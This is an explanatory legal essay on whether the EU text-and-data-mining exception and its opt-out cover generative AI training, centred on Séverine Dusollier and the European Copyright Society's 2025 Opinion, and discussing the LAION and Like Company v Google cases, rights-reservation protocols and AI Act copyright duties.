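# Séverine Dusollier on whether EU text-and-data-mining opt-outs cover generative AI training

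## Dusollier's writings and the EU rules they interpret

Generative AI models learn from very large collections of text, images and sound, much of which is under copyright. To train a model, a developer normally has to copy these works. In the European Union, copying a copyright work is unlawful unless the rightholder agrees or the law provides an exception. The rightholder is whoever holds the copyright or a related right, often a publisher or producer rather than the author. In 2019 the EU created an exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data. Anyone may use it, including companies, but rightholders can exclude their works by reserving their rights, which is usually called opting out. AI companies now rely on this exception when they train on works they have not licensed, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers such training.

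Séverine Dusollier, a professor of intellectual property at Sciences Po Law School in Paris, is one of the scholars who have tried to answer that question. She works on copyright exceptions, authorship and the contracts through which authors and performers transfer their rights. According to the European University Institute in Florence, she is a founding member of the European Copyright Society, an association of copyright scholars, and a member of the French copyright council.

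### The texts that carry her position

The earlier of the two main texts, Dusollier's *The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market* (2020), is a 52-page article in the Common Market Law Review. It surveys the whole of Directive (EU) 2019/790, often called the DSM or CDSM Directive, and its subtitle gives her verdict: "some progress, a few bad choices, and an overall failed ambition". In the abstract, she singles out two provisions as particularly contested, neither of them about text and data mining (TDM): Article 15, which gives press publishers a new right in their online news, and Article 17, which makes video-sharing platforms license or filter what their users upload. She discusses the TDM exception in the first part of her analysis, among the changes meant to fit copyright exceptions to digital needs. She finds the provisions that protect authors and performers in their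 contracts the most promising.

That shows little more than how she saw TDM's place in the Directive in 2020. ChatGPT came out two years later, so it would be a mistake to read the article as a view on generative AI.

The source for that is the European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), an Opinion dated January 2025. Dusollier drafted it with Martin Kretschmer (Glasgow), Thomas Margoni (Leuven), Péter Mezei (Szeged), João Pedro Quintais (Amsterdam) and Ole-Andreas Rognstad (Oslo). Dusollier, Kretschmer and colleagues announced it on the Kluwer Copyright Blog on 7 February 2025, in *European Copyright Society Opinion on Copyright and Generative AI*.

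The Society was founded in 2012 and takes no money or instructions from interest groups. Its Opinions give the views of a majority of its members and do not bind the rest. Seventeen professors signed this one, including its six drafters. Another member, Alexander Peukert, did not take part and took no position on its contents. At the time, he was chairing the group writing the copyright rules of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that AI companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

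The Opinion gives the views of a group of professors and has no legal force. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation of the Directive, and national judges are free to ignore the Opinion. It is also cautious. On most of its six topics, which range from the scope of the TDM exceptions to authors' pay, the drafters ask the EU to clarify the law and commit themselves to an answer only on some points. Six people wrote it for a majority to sign, so Dusollier might have put some points differently if she were writing alone.

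Under her own name, Dusollier has presented a series of talks on generative AI, but their abstracts do not discuss the opt-out. In the abstract that the EUI published, she argues that generative AI makes only "computational use of data" and does not reproduce the expression in an image, so infringement claims "might lack legal ground". She returned to the difficulty of such claims in a public lecture in March 2026, Bournemouth University's *The uneasy copyright claims against generative AI* (2026), where she worried that copyright might end up protecting the investment of those who aggregate works and no longer the authors and performers. A joint talk with the artist and researcher Nicolas Malevé, The Photographers' Gallery's *How AI Unmakes Images* (2026), dealt with a similar dilemma for artists. These talks help explain her general view of copyright and AI, but the Opinion is the main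 source for her position on the opt-out.

### Why mining needs a legal basis at all

Copyright does not normally stop anyone from learning facts from a book. Suppose a dictionary publisher wants to know how often a new word appeared in ten years of newspapers. An employee could read the papers and keep a tally without permission, because reading is not copying. A computer program doing the same job has to copy the articles onto a server, or at least into memory. The publisher has to justify those copies, even though the resulting tally is a fact that no one owns.

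This follows from the breadth of the reproduction right in EU law. Article 2 of the 2001 Information Society Directive (InfoSoc) gives authors the exclusive right to permit or forbid copying, whether temporary or permanent, in whole or in part. Dusollier and her co-drafters recall in a footnote that the EU legislature had already chosen, in its 1991 directive on computer programs, to count even fleeting technical copies as reproductions. They add that it could have chosen otherwise and that several copyright scholars, including some who signed the Opinion, still object to that choice.

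The Opinion is in some tension here with what Dusollier argues when writing alone. The European Copyright Society concedes that it is not obvious at first sight that the reproduction right covers every case of training a generative model. Working from the law as it stands, it then says that mining copyright works appears in most cases to involve reproducing them, and so requires either permission or an exception. It adds that the EU legislature assumed the same in recital 105 of the AI Act (a recital is an explanatory paragraph in the preamble to an EU law).

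Dusollier's argument about "computational use", by contrast, suggests that the opt-out may not matter. If training involved no copying of anything that copyright protects, developers would need no exception, and opting out of it would do nothing for the rightholder. Her argument is strongest for what happens inside the model, where an image survives, if at all, as an adjustment to many numerical values. It is weaker for the step before, because someone usually has to download the images, and it is hard to call that anything but copying. She makes the argument tentatively, and the rest of the legal analysis assumes that there is a reproduction that needs an exception.

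### The two mining exceptions

Article 2(2) of the Directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" used to get information from digital text and data, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. The definition does not limit who does the analysis or what they later do with the results. The Directive also does not mention artificial intelligence by name, as the French jurist and librarian Maurel (2025) noted in a presentation. Whether training a generative model counts as mining is therefore a matter of interpretation.

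Two exceptions use this definition. Article 3 of the Directive, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in April 2019, covers research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums. They may copy works to mine them for scientific research if they have lawful access, for example through a subscription. They may keep the copies securely for further research, including to check their results. Rightholders cannot opt out of Article 3, and any contract clause that contradicts it is unenforceable.

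Article 4 (*Exception or limitation for text and data mining*) is open to everyone, for any purpose. Articles 3 and 4 both lift the rights in ordinary works, databases and press publications, but only Article 4 also lifts the rights in computer programs. A software company can therefore rely on Article 4 to mine other people's code, which a university cannot do under Article 3.

In return, Article 4 has stricter conditions. Like a research organisation, the miner must start from works that are lawfully accessible. This rules out a pirated novel but generally allows material that a publisher has put on the open web. The miner may then keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. The dictionary publisher can easily comply by deleting the newspapers once the count is finished. The rule is harder to apply to a company that trains a new model every few months and wants to reuse the same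 collection. To keep it, the company would have to argue that the mining is still going on.

The third condition matters most for generative AI. Under Article 4(3), the exception applies only if the rightholder has not "expressly reserved" the use of the work "in an appropriate manner". For content publicly available online, the Directive gives machine-readable means as an example. It gives no further detail, and the French Sénat, the upper house of parliament, has remarked on this gap in its work on AI companies that invoke the exception as the legal basis for their activities.

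Normally, anyone who wants to copy a work has to ask the rightholder first, but under Article 4 a rightholder who does nothing has in effect allowed the mining. Maurel describes this mechanism as unprecedented for an exception and reports that the cultural industries have criticised it heavily. "Unprecedented" goes slightly too far, because the InfoSoc Directive had already let member states allow the press to reuse published articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless that use was expressly reserved. The idea goes back to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. But that was a narrow rule for newspapers and broadcasters, while Article 4 applies the same technique to everything that can be lawfully accessed, including the work of photographers who have never heard of it.

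Before generative AI was widely used, this looked to many people like a reasonable compromise on data analysis. Two of Dusollier's later co-drafters, Margoni and Kretschmer (2021), studied the exceptions as a case of using copyright law to enable emerging technologies. They summarized Article 4 as allowing anyone to mine text and data unless rightholders "contract-out".

Article 4(4) keeps the two regimes separate by providing that Article 4 does not affect Article 3. If a newspaper reserves its rights, an AI company has to stop mining and ask for a licence, while a university with a subscription can carry on mining for research. In practice the separation may be less complete, because a publisher that wants to keep AI companies out may block all automated access to its site, including by researchers' programs. Dusollier and her co-drafters want the EU to examine how opt-outs affect the supply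 of sources that researchers can lawfully access.

These rules may change, since the European Commission is reviewing the Directive. In its reply to the call for evidence, the advocacy group EARE (2026) asked the Commission to drop the distinction between commercial and non-commercial research and to consider wider mining exceptions with fewer restrictions or none. It also wanted opt-outs under Article 4 to be clear, machine-readable and workable.

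### The three-step test

A use that meets every condition of Article 4 must also pass the three-step test, which EU law applies to copyright exceptions. The test comes from the Berne Convention and is now in Article 5(5) of the InfoSoc Directive, and the 2019 Copyright Directive extends it to the mining exceptions. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the rightholder. A use that fails any of these requirements falls outside the exception.

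The first step rules out exceptions so broad or vague that they in effect cancel the right. "Normal exploitation" in the second step means, roughly, the ways rightholders ordinarily earn money from a work or can be expected to. For instance, if news publishers sell access to their archives for mining, a rule that let everyone mine the archives for free could destroy that trade. The third step rules out only disproportionate harm to the rightholder, since almost any exception causes some harm.

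The opt-out bears on the last two steps. A publisher that sells mining licences can reserve its rights and go on selling them, which makes it easier to defend Article 4 as compatible with the test. That defence is weaker where the opt-out fails to protect a rightholder, either because they did not know about it or because no software could read their reservation. There is also a dispute about whether the relevant harm is only that caused by copying works for training, or also that caused by competition from the finished model's output.

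Article 53(1)(c) of the 2024 AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. These are models that can do many different tasks, and large generative models are the main example. The policy must, in particular, provide for identifying and respecting reservations of rights under Article 4(3) of the 2019 Copyright Directive.

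## Whether the exception covers training a generative model

Dusollier and her co-drafters conclude that the Article 4 exception applies to training, partly because the duty in Article 53(1)(c) would make little sense if it did not. A provider can only respect an opt-out from an exception that it would otherwise use. In its Opinion, the European Copyright Society acknowledges that the point is disputed but holds that Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive both apply to the development of generative models, "albeit not necessarily covering all aspects of it". On this view, a company may rely on Article 4 for much, perhaps all, of the training, but needs another legal basis for what it does with the finished model.

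### The case for treating training as mining

The drafters rely partly on the definition of TDM, which is very broad. A language model consists of billions of numerical values, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model stretches of text, makes it predict the next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the right word becomes more likely. After enough repetitions, the parameters record which words tend to follow which others, and in what contexts. Training fits the definition fairly well because it is an automated technique that analyses text and produces a very large collection of patterns and correlations. The Directive does not require that humans be able to read these patterns.

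Neither the definition of text and data mining nor Article 4 depends on the miner's purpose. This weakens the objection that an AI company trains a chatbot to write, whereas a dictionary publisher counting uses of a new word is trying to find something out. The objection also points out that a model learning to write has to pick up how authors express things, which copyright protects. It has some force as an account of what legislators had in mind in 2019, and the drafters concede that nobody could then have fully anticipated generative AI.

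The drafters also rely on the AI Act. Under Recital 105 and Article 53(1)(c), model providers who mine works are expected to respect reservations made under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, which presupposes that Article 4 is relevant to building a model.

This second ground is good evidence but does not settle the matter. The AI Act shows how the EU legislature understood the 2019 Directive in 2024, but it did not change the Directive's definition of mining. Recitals are not binding on their own, and recital 108 confirms that the Act does not change how copyright rules are enforced. A sceptic could also read Article 53(1)(c) as covering only the mining that providers do when they gather and filter data, leaving the status of training open, though this reading is strained because the duty applies to companies as providers of models.

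Even where the exception is relevant, the drafters require each act of copying to count as mining under the definition and to be a reproduction of the kind that Articles 3 and 4 permit. A developer who copies a work for a purpose other than mining therefore needs a licence or a different exception. The drafters also doubt whether all training involves reproduction, or extraction under the separate database right, and this doubt favours developers.

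In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio (2026) argues that training a language model is not reproduction as such, because the model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. This is close to what Dusollier has said under her own name about "computational use". Bonadio says more empirical evidence on the technical steps would be valuable. As a fallback, Bonadio argues that if training does involve temporary copies, Article 4 permits them unless the rightholder has validly opted out. The fallback looks safer, because the main argument has the same problem as Dusollier's, which is that a developer usually has to copy the content into a data set first, according to an article on Verfassungsblog (2025).

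### What happens to a work at each stage

Suppose a songwriter publishes her lyrics on her own website without a paywall or a reservation of rights. An AI company's crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, downloads them. The download is the clearest act of copying in the process, and Article 4 allows it because the page is lawfully accessible and the company is collecting text to mine.

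The company then cleans the text, removes duplicates and converts the words into numbers, making further copies in the process. The drafters ask whether everything that leads up to training counts as mining, and leave the question partly open. Preparation presumably counts, since nobody can analyse a large body of text without first getting it into usable form. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the IPKat copyright blog, treats both collecting lawfully accessible data and copying it while developing the algorithm as mining.

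The mining exceptions in Articles 3 and 4 permit only reproduction and extraction. They do not cover making the lyrics available to the public, which the company would do if it put the collection online for other developers to download. A data set that only lists where works can be found, like the one in the German LAION case, largely avoids this problem, but whoever uses the list still needs a legal basis for downloading the works.

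During training, the computer loads the lyrics into memory, often more than once. Article 4 also covers these short-lived copies, for the same reason as before. Adjusting the parameters usually raises no copyright problem, because one song among billions of texts shifts the values by a tiny amount and nobody could get the lyrics back out.

However, a model trained on the same text many times may become able to reproduce it almost word for word, which specialists call memorisation. Popular song lyrics are especially prone to this because many websites carry them. One can then argue that the model contains a copy of the work, even though no one can point to where it is stored. In January 2025 the drafters saw "significant legal uncertainty" on this point and did not try to resolve it.

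That November, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled that OpenAI's models had unlawfully used lyrics by nine German authors, according to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026). GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The court accepted that the mining exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble its training data, but refused to extend it to the memorised lyrics, reasoning that keeping a work in reproducible form is not analysis of it. The judgment came from a court of first instance, was open to appeal when it was issued, and does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU.

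The ruling fits the drafters' two conditions well because the memorised text is a reproduction but not mining. The result is awkward for developers, since a company can lawfully copy and train on the songwriter's lyrics and still end up with an infringing model if the model memorises them. The company may also be unable to tell in advance which texts the model will memorise.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization* treats memorisation as an unintentional error, which might give developers a defence under a different exception, the one for including a work incidentally in other material. That exception fits a poster that happens to hang in the background of a film. It is hard to extend to lyrics that a chatbot will recite at length on request, and an unintended copy is normally still a copy.

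Once the model is ready, the company may sell access to it, build it into a product, or let others download it. According to the drafters, the mining exceptions cover none of these uses. This often matters little, because copyright does not give the songwriter a right to stop the sale of a statistical model. It matters if the model contains her lyrics, because each download then arguably makes a new copy of them, which the company cannot justify as mining. The drafters also want clarification about models that researchers train under Article 3 and a company then uses commercially.

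The last stage is output. If a user asks for the song and the chatbot supplies it, the company may be liable for reproducing it and communicating it to the public. Article 4 is no defence, because nobody is analysing anything at that point. A new song in a similar mood usually doesn't infringe, because copyright protects particular lyrics, not a style or genre.

### Which harms count under the three-step test

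That new song may still cost the songwriter money. Training can deprive her of the fee that the AI company might have paid to use her lyrics, and of customers who settle for generated songs. The second loss could easily be larger.

The drafters nevertheless consider competition from AI output legally irrelevant to the exception, even where that output replaces human work. In their view, a court that applies the three-step test to Article 4 must ask whether mining for training conflicts with normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudices the rightholder. It may not consider what happens once the finished model is on the market. The licensing of data sets for mining "might be relevant", because that trade takes place at the training stage. They add that they are interpreting EU law, not judging whether the result is desirable.

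The argument follows from their account of the stages. Article 4 excuses copying only for analysis, so any later use needs its own justification, and it seems natural to address the harm from each use where it occurs. But much of the harm is then never addressed. The songwriter has no claim against a generated song that copies none of hers, and under the drafters' reading she cannot challenge the training over the customers she loses either. This may be the right result under copyright law, which has never guaranteed authors freedom from competition. But the competing product here exists only because someone copied works like hers, which an ordinary competitor does not need to do.

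Tim Dornis and Nicola Lucchi take the opposite view in *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025). They argue that AI output that serves as a functional substitute for original works can affect their normal exploitation. They accept that substitution is not a formal criterion of infringement, but consider it relevant to whether an exception applies and passes the three-step test. They conclude that the mining exception does not fit generative uses.

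The drafters are right to look only at the effects of the copying if the exception permits copying as an isolated act. But if it permits copying in order to build a generator, the generator's effects are foreseeable, and it seems artificial to ignore them. The test does not specify how far ahead a court should look. A practical objection to Dornis and Lucchi's approach is that a company would have to judge the legality of its training by the model's later effects on many markets, which nobody knows when the training starts. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* concludes more cautiously from the test that courts should assess each case individually and avoid general verdicts about training.

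The licensing market makes the exception harder to justify even on the drafters' narrower reading. They report that news publishers, stock image companies and others already sell AI companies access to their collections, often exclusively, and that the field is in effect "moving to licensing as a default". If developers are ready to pay for training data, free mining might conflict with a normal way of earning money from works. But an exception always deprives someone of a fee they might have charged. If every lost fee counted, no exception could survive once people started selling licences for the use it permits. The opt-out eases the conflict only for rightholders whose reservations work, and the drafters do not say how much weight to give the licensing market for the others.

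### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice of the EU has its first chance to rule on these questions in case C-250/25, Like Company v Google. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian web portals, claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini's language models and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Budapest Regional Court referred four questions to the Court of Justice. Two of them are whether training falls under the publisher's reproduction right and whether the mining exception permits it.

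The case is poorly suited to settling the larger issue. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the only example from the publisher, Like Company, is a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to a lake. Gemini's answer gave the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned. Like Company also confirmed at the hearing that it was not claiming copyright in its articles. It relies only on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the Directive.

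In a 2026 comment on the case, the European Copyright Society urged the Court to be cautious. It found the complaint plausible but called the reference "factually murky" and warned that the implications could be far-reaching. Dusollier did not help draft the comment.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose independent advice does not bind the Court, proposed that it decline to answer the two training questions (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). According to the Court's press release, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), he reasons that there is no evidence that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and that training is in any case not an "online use" of a press publication. The second reason would put training entirely outside the press publishers' right. That reasoning fits a little awkwardly with Article 4, which lists that right among those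 to which it makes an exception, although other kinds of mining might involve online use. It does not affect the copyright that journalists or publishers hold in individual articles.

Szpunar addresses training anyway, for completeness, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. He finds that training a language model on protected works involves reproduction, whereas the Society's drafters hesitate over whether all training does. He treats the stages up to and including training separately from the trained model, and concludes from the wording, context and purpose of the mining exception that it generally permits the copying. Under the limits he sets, as Cornelißen (2026) describes them in *EuGH-Gutachten*, developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get round technical protection measures, and they must respect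 valid opt-outs.

Szpunar also finds that the exception passes all three steps of the test, which is more than the Society's drafters committed to. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) examines the market claims he relies on. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. The drafters say these facts might count against the exception, but he sees no conflict with normal exploitation. He also points to the considerable transaction costs of individual licences and suggests that a tariff may work better where such costs are high. He and the drafters reach similar conclusions about competition from AI output, but for different reasons. They exclude it because it arises after training, while he observes that copyright does not protect against competition as such.

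His conclusion on the three-step test depends on his account of the market, and Schrepel found that 18 of the 34 statements in that account cite no source. Schrepel accepts that this does not make them wrong and regards several as standard. Still, whether free training seriously damages a licensing market is partly a question of fact, so a court with better evidence about prices and lost deals could reach a different conclusion.

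Szpunar is less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers, which he considers the relevant part of the case. Gemini retrieves current articles from the web and uses them to compose its replies. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he thinks this can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts in the article. As Rijo notes, the dolphin summary does not appear to meet the test for wording. This supports the Society's view that the lawfulness of training does not settle the lawfulness of output.

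The judges began deliberating in November 2026, when Cornelißen reported that the Court had set no date for its judgment. If they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will rule on chatbot answers and leave the training question for a later case. National courts would then have Szpunar's provisional view but no binding interpretation of Article 4.

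## How rights are reserved and what the AI Act requires of model providers

Article 4(3) of the 2019 Copyright Directive mentions machine-readable means only as an example of how to reserve rights in a work that is publicly available online. Recital 18 is stricter and treats them as the only appropriate means for such works. It counts both metadata and a website's terms and conditions as machine-readable. For other works, such as a printed book, a contract or a unilateral declaration may be enough. The reference to terms and conditions is awkward because lawyers write them for people, and it is not obvious when a machine can be said to read them. Other words in Article 4(3) are unclear too, and *A Thousand Times No* (2025), a discussion of opt-outs in the Journal of the Copyright Society, asks what "expressly" means and who counts as a rightholder.

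### The forms a reservation can take

The most common way to reserve rights is a robots.txt file, a short text file in which a website's operator tells crawlers to stay out of the whole site or parts of it, such as a single folder. The file addresses crawlers by name, and publishers currently need a separate command for every bot, as CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) explains. A site also can't use it to allow crawling for one purpose and refuse it for another unless the company offers a separate name for each. Google does this with "Google-Extended", which a site can refuse without disappearing from Google's search results. Only the site's operator can edit the file, so a photographer whose pictures are on an agency's site can't use it to opt them out.

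In late October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that by 2027 they would support a single robots.txt instruction that lets a site refuse AI training by all crawlers. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that the instruction is not a standard. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted it as an individual draft, which anyone may do, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. It could still become the usual method because all four companies have promised to support it. It covers only training, so a site cannot use it to set rules for search or for chatbots that fetch pages to answer a question.

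Abu-Fadel (2026) stresses in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers would depend on companies to honour the signal. This is true of the technical protocol, but in the EU a company that ignores the signal may lose the Article 4 exception, because a reservation can be valid without using an official standard.

Publishers can also use the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which French publishers developed through a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium. It combines a yes-or-no flag with an optional file of licensing terms, such as a duty to pay. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, which puts the technology industry's case, objects that the flag adds nothing to robots.txt and can contradict it. For example, a site's flag might refuse all mining while its robots.txt file allows OpenAI's crawler. The objection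 has some force, but a publisher that has licensed its articles only to OpenAI may want exactly that result.

Metadata, by contrast, is part of the file. A reservation that a photographer writes into an image's information fields travels with every intact copy. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, says that the IPTC metadata format has carried rights information this way for more than 20 years. The Disruptive Competition Project replies that anyone can alter metadata, that web platforms routinely strip it when they compress images, and that it does not prove who owns the copyright.

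Website terms in ordinary language can express much more. A publisher can allow academic research, refuse commercial training and name a price in one paragraph. But a crawler has to find that paragraph, which is usually on a different page from the work, and interpret it correctly.

A registry would avoid many of these problems. Rightholders would list their works in a central database, and developers would check their training data against it. The European Commission is studying a registry that uses digital fingerprints, codes computed from the content, so that software could recognise any copy of a work. According to Out-Law, the study found that existing opt-out methods are often fragmented and in many cases "insufficiently effective in practice". But someone would have to check that registrants own the works they list, and compulsory registration is legally risky because the Berne Convention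 does not let states make copyright protection depend on formalities. The Commission describes the registry as a complementary method.

### The LAION case

The best-known European case on opt-outs raised the issue of whether ordinary language counts as machine-readable. LAION, a German non-profit association, was compiling a free data set for training image generators. The set links more than 5.85 billion images to text descriptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. To check that a description matched its picture, LAION had to download and analyse the picture. It downloaded one by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website.

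The agency's terms prohibited using "automated programs" to scrape or download content. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, Kneschke sued, arguing that the prohibition was a valid opt-out and that LAION therefore could not rely on the general mining exception.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024. It applied the German version of the Article 3 exception, reasoning that compiling a data set can be a step towards later scientific findings and that LAION had made this one available free of charge. Since rightholders cannot opt out of Article 3, the agency's clause made no difference to the result.

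The judges nevertheless suggested that a reservation in ordinary language might be machine-readable. They pointed to the AI Act, which expects model providers to use state-of-the-art technologies to find reservations. They thought it would be inconsistent to let companies build ever better language models under the mining exception without expecting them to use such models to read an opt-out. The argument is attractive, but the remarks were not part of the judgment, as a lawyer told Law360.

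Dusollier and her co-drafters wrote their Opinion a few months later. They were more concerned about how the judgment related Article 3 to Article 4, especially about companies that might use research data sets to avoid the opt-out.

On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal. According to Freshfields, it held that both the research exception and the general one covered LAION's copying, and that the opt-out was not machine-readable, as required. The German statute helped LAION because it requires reservations for online works to be machine-readable, whereas Article 4(3) gives machine-readability only as an example. heise online's *AI Training* adds that the court divided the burden of proof, so that the rightholder must provide the machine-readable reservation and the user must prove that they complied with it.

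The appeal judgment is a limited setback for anyone who relies on website terms, because Kneschke would have lost under the research exception even if his opt-out had been valid. The court also allowed a further appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists the case as pending at the German Federal Court of Justice.

Courts elsewhere have also disagreed. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes two rulings that did not involve AI training. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that a reservation needs no particular technical standard, but that automated systems must be able to detect and process it in practice. In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court accepted a scraping ban in a policy on a public web page, which comes close to treating anything online as machine-readable.

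Advocate General Szpunar takes a middle position in Like Company v Google. By Cornelißen's account, he accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended, and thinks that website terms may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. This test seems sensible, but its result changes with the technology. A clause that no crawler could interpret in 2021 might be a valid reservation today, and neither the publisher nor the developer could easily tell when it became one.

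The dispute is partly about whether developers or rightholders should do the work. If opt-outs in ordinary language count, developers have to build software that finds and interprets millions of differently worded clauses; otherwise, every rightholder has to learn a technical protocol. Developers are better equipped for the work, since they make the software that reads text. But a vague clause can mislead a person as easily as a machine. For example, a reader can't tell from a ban on "automated programs" whether its author objected to mining or only to heavy traffic.

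### What providers must do under the AI Act

Dusollier and her co-drafters broadly interpret the duty in Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act to "put in place" a copyright policy. In their view, a provider must write the policy, keep it up to date, carry it out and publish it. They also think the policy must be meaningful, by which they mean that rightholders can effectively keep their works out of training. Providers of free and open-source models have the same duty, although the Act exempts them from some other documentation rules.

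The drafters argue that the public must have access to the policy required by Article 53(1)(c) because that provision does not limit who can see it, whereas Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to give technical documentation only to the authorities, on request. This is not very convincing. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to "make publicly available" a summary of their training content, so the legislature evidently knew how to require publication and did not use those words for the policy.

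The final Code of Practice, which applies from August 2025, matches the drafters' position on most of this but not on publication. Signatories commit to draw up, keep up to date and implement a copyright policy, but the Code only encourages them to publish a summary of it. A photographer may therefore be unable to read the full policy of a company that has met all its commitments under the Code.

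Signatories to the Code promise to honour opt-outs by using crawlers that respect robots.txt, and later versions of that protocol if the IETF shows that they are workable, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). They also promise to respect other appropriate machine-readable protocols that standards bodies adopt or that stakeholders agree on in an EU-level process. Companies that have not signed must still comply with Article 53, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, supervises them too.

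The summary under Article 53(1)(d) is meant to let outsiders see what data a model was trained on. The drafters argue that, to be useful, it should include how and when the provider respected opt-outs. The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. In a reply that the Assemblée nationale reproduces, the Commission said the template would make it clearer which opt-out solutions providers respect. Providers must also name their crawlers, give the period in which they collected data, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

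The summary covers "how" fairly well in general terms. It covers "when" only roughly, because a collection period does not show the date a crawler visited a particular site or what the site's robots.txt file contained that day. It can show that a large site was scraped, but rarely whether a particular work was. The Commission recommends that providers answer rightholders' questions about specific domains, but they do not have to. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar nevertheless refers to the summary when he considers how rightholders can check that a company respected their opt-out.

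Complying with the AI Act also does not prove that a company has complied with copyright law. A provider might follow every protocol in the Code and still copy a work that its owner had validly reserved in another way. The drafters asked how the two sets of rules relate, and the Commission answered that the Court of Justice must ultimately decide what Article 4(3) means.

### Which technologies, whose reservation and when

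The Opinion asks the EU to settle which technologies count, who may opt out, when, and where. It also asks for regular review of the technologies so that no single solution becomes mandatory. The Commission has adopted a similar plan to publish a list of generally agreed protocols and review it at least every two years, as CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports. The consultation questionnaire, to which Open Future (2026) responded, made clear that the list would not limit other ways of reserving rights.

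CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* reports that the consultation considered seven protocols and found strong disagreement. *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions*, from the German digital industry association Bitkom, concludes that none of the seven solutions it examined had achieved significant market adoption. CEPIC wants the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata alongside the other protocols, while the Disruptive Competition Project regards robots.txt as the only method mature enough. Participants disagreed again at a workshop on 2 June 2026, and the Commission delayed the next one. The Disruptive Competition Project also complains that the Commission kept technology companies' trade associations out of the workshops.

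In October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still found no agreed standard and called for one, along with an EU registry. As of December 2026, the Code names only one protocol, robots.txt, and the Commission has not yet published its list. A rightholder who uses metadata or TDMRep may well have a valid reservation under Article 4(3), but cannot rely on crawlers to look for it.

The drafters' question about who may opt out is difficult because Article 4(3) refers to the rightholder, but a work often has several, and the person who controls the website may not be one of them. In the LAION case, the photographer relied on a clause that the agency had written. An agency that has no right to license a picture for training may not be able to reserve that right on the photographer's behalf.

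The drafters are particularly concerned about "press-release-like" reservations, in which a collective management organisation or a publishing house announces that it reserves the rights in everything it represents. This saves thousands of authors from having to act individually. But a crawler that visits a songwriter's website will not detect an announcement on another site, and the announcement may not identify the works it covers. Under the Hamburg appeal court's approach, such a reservation would probably fail for works online. The Code does not settle the matter, because it lets collective management organisations send complaints to signatories on behalf of rightholders but does not give them the power to reserve rights.

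Timing raises a similar problem. If a company copied a news site's articles in March and the site added a reservation in June, the copying was presumably lawful because there was no reservation yet. Whether the company may train a new model on those copies in September is less clear. The company can argue that the exception covers the copies for as long as the mining lasts. The publisher can reply that the new training run makes further reproductions, which the exception no longer covers. The drafters ask whether a reservation made after mining has any effect, but there is no answer in the Code or the template. The Code's main commitment concerns what crawlers do when they visit a site, so it works best for reservations already in place by then.

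### Where the reservation has to be

Finally, the drafters ask whether rightholders should make a reservation at the source, meaning the site from which the work is accessible, or for each individual work. They give the example of a form on a developer's website through which rightholders can exclude particular works. Metadata within a file also attaches the reservation to the individual work.

A photographer might post a picture on her own website, where a robots.txt file disallows all AI crawlers, and also allow a magazine to publish it on a site that has no reservation of rights. An AI company's crawler that obeys robots.txt would skip her site but download the picture from the magazine's.

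The company appears to have kept its promise under the Code, because its crawler respected robots.txt on both sites. That does not settle whether it infringed copyright. Article 4(3) refers to reserving the use of works, not of copies or web addresses. Read literally, the photographer has reserved the picture itself, so the company may not mine it from any site. But the company had no practical way of knowing that, and it is hard to call a reservation machine-readable if no machine that finds the picture can detect it. If only the site the copy came from counts, the company may mine the picture because the magazine did not reserve it, even though the photographer never agreed to that.

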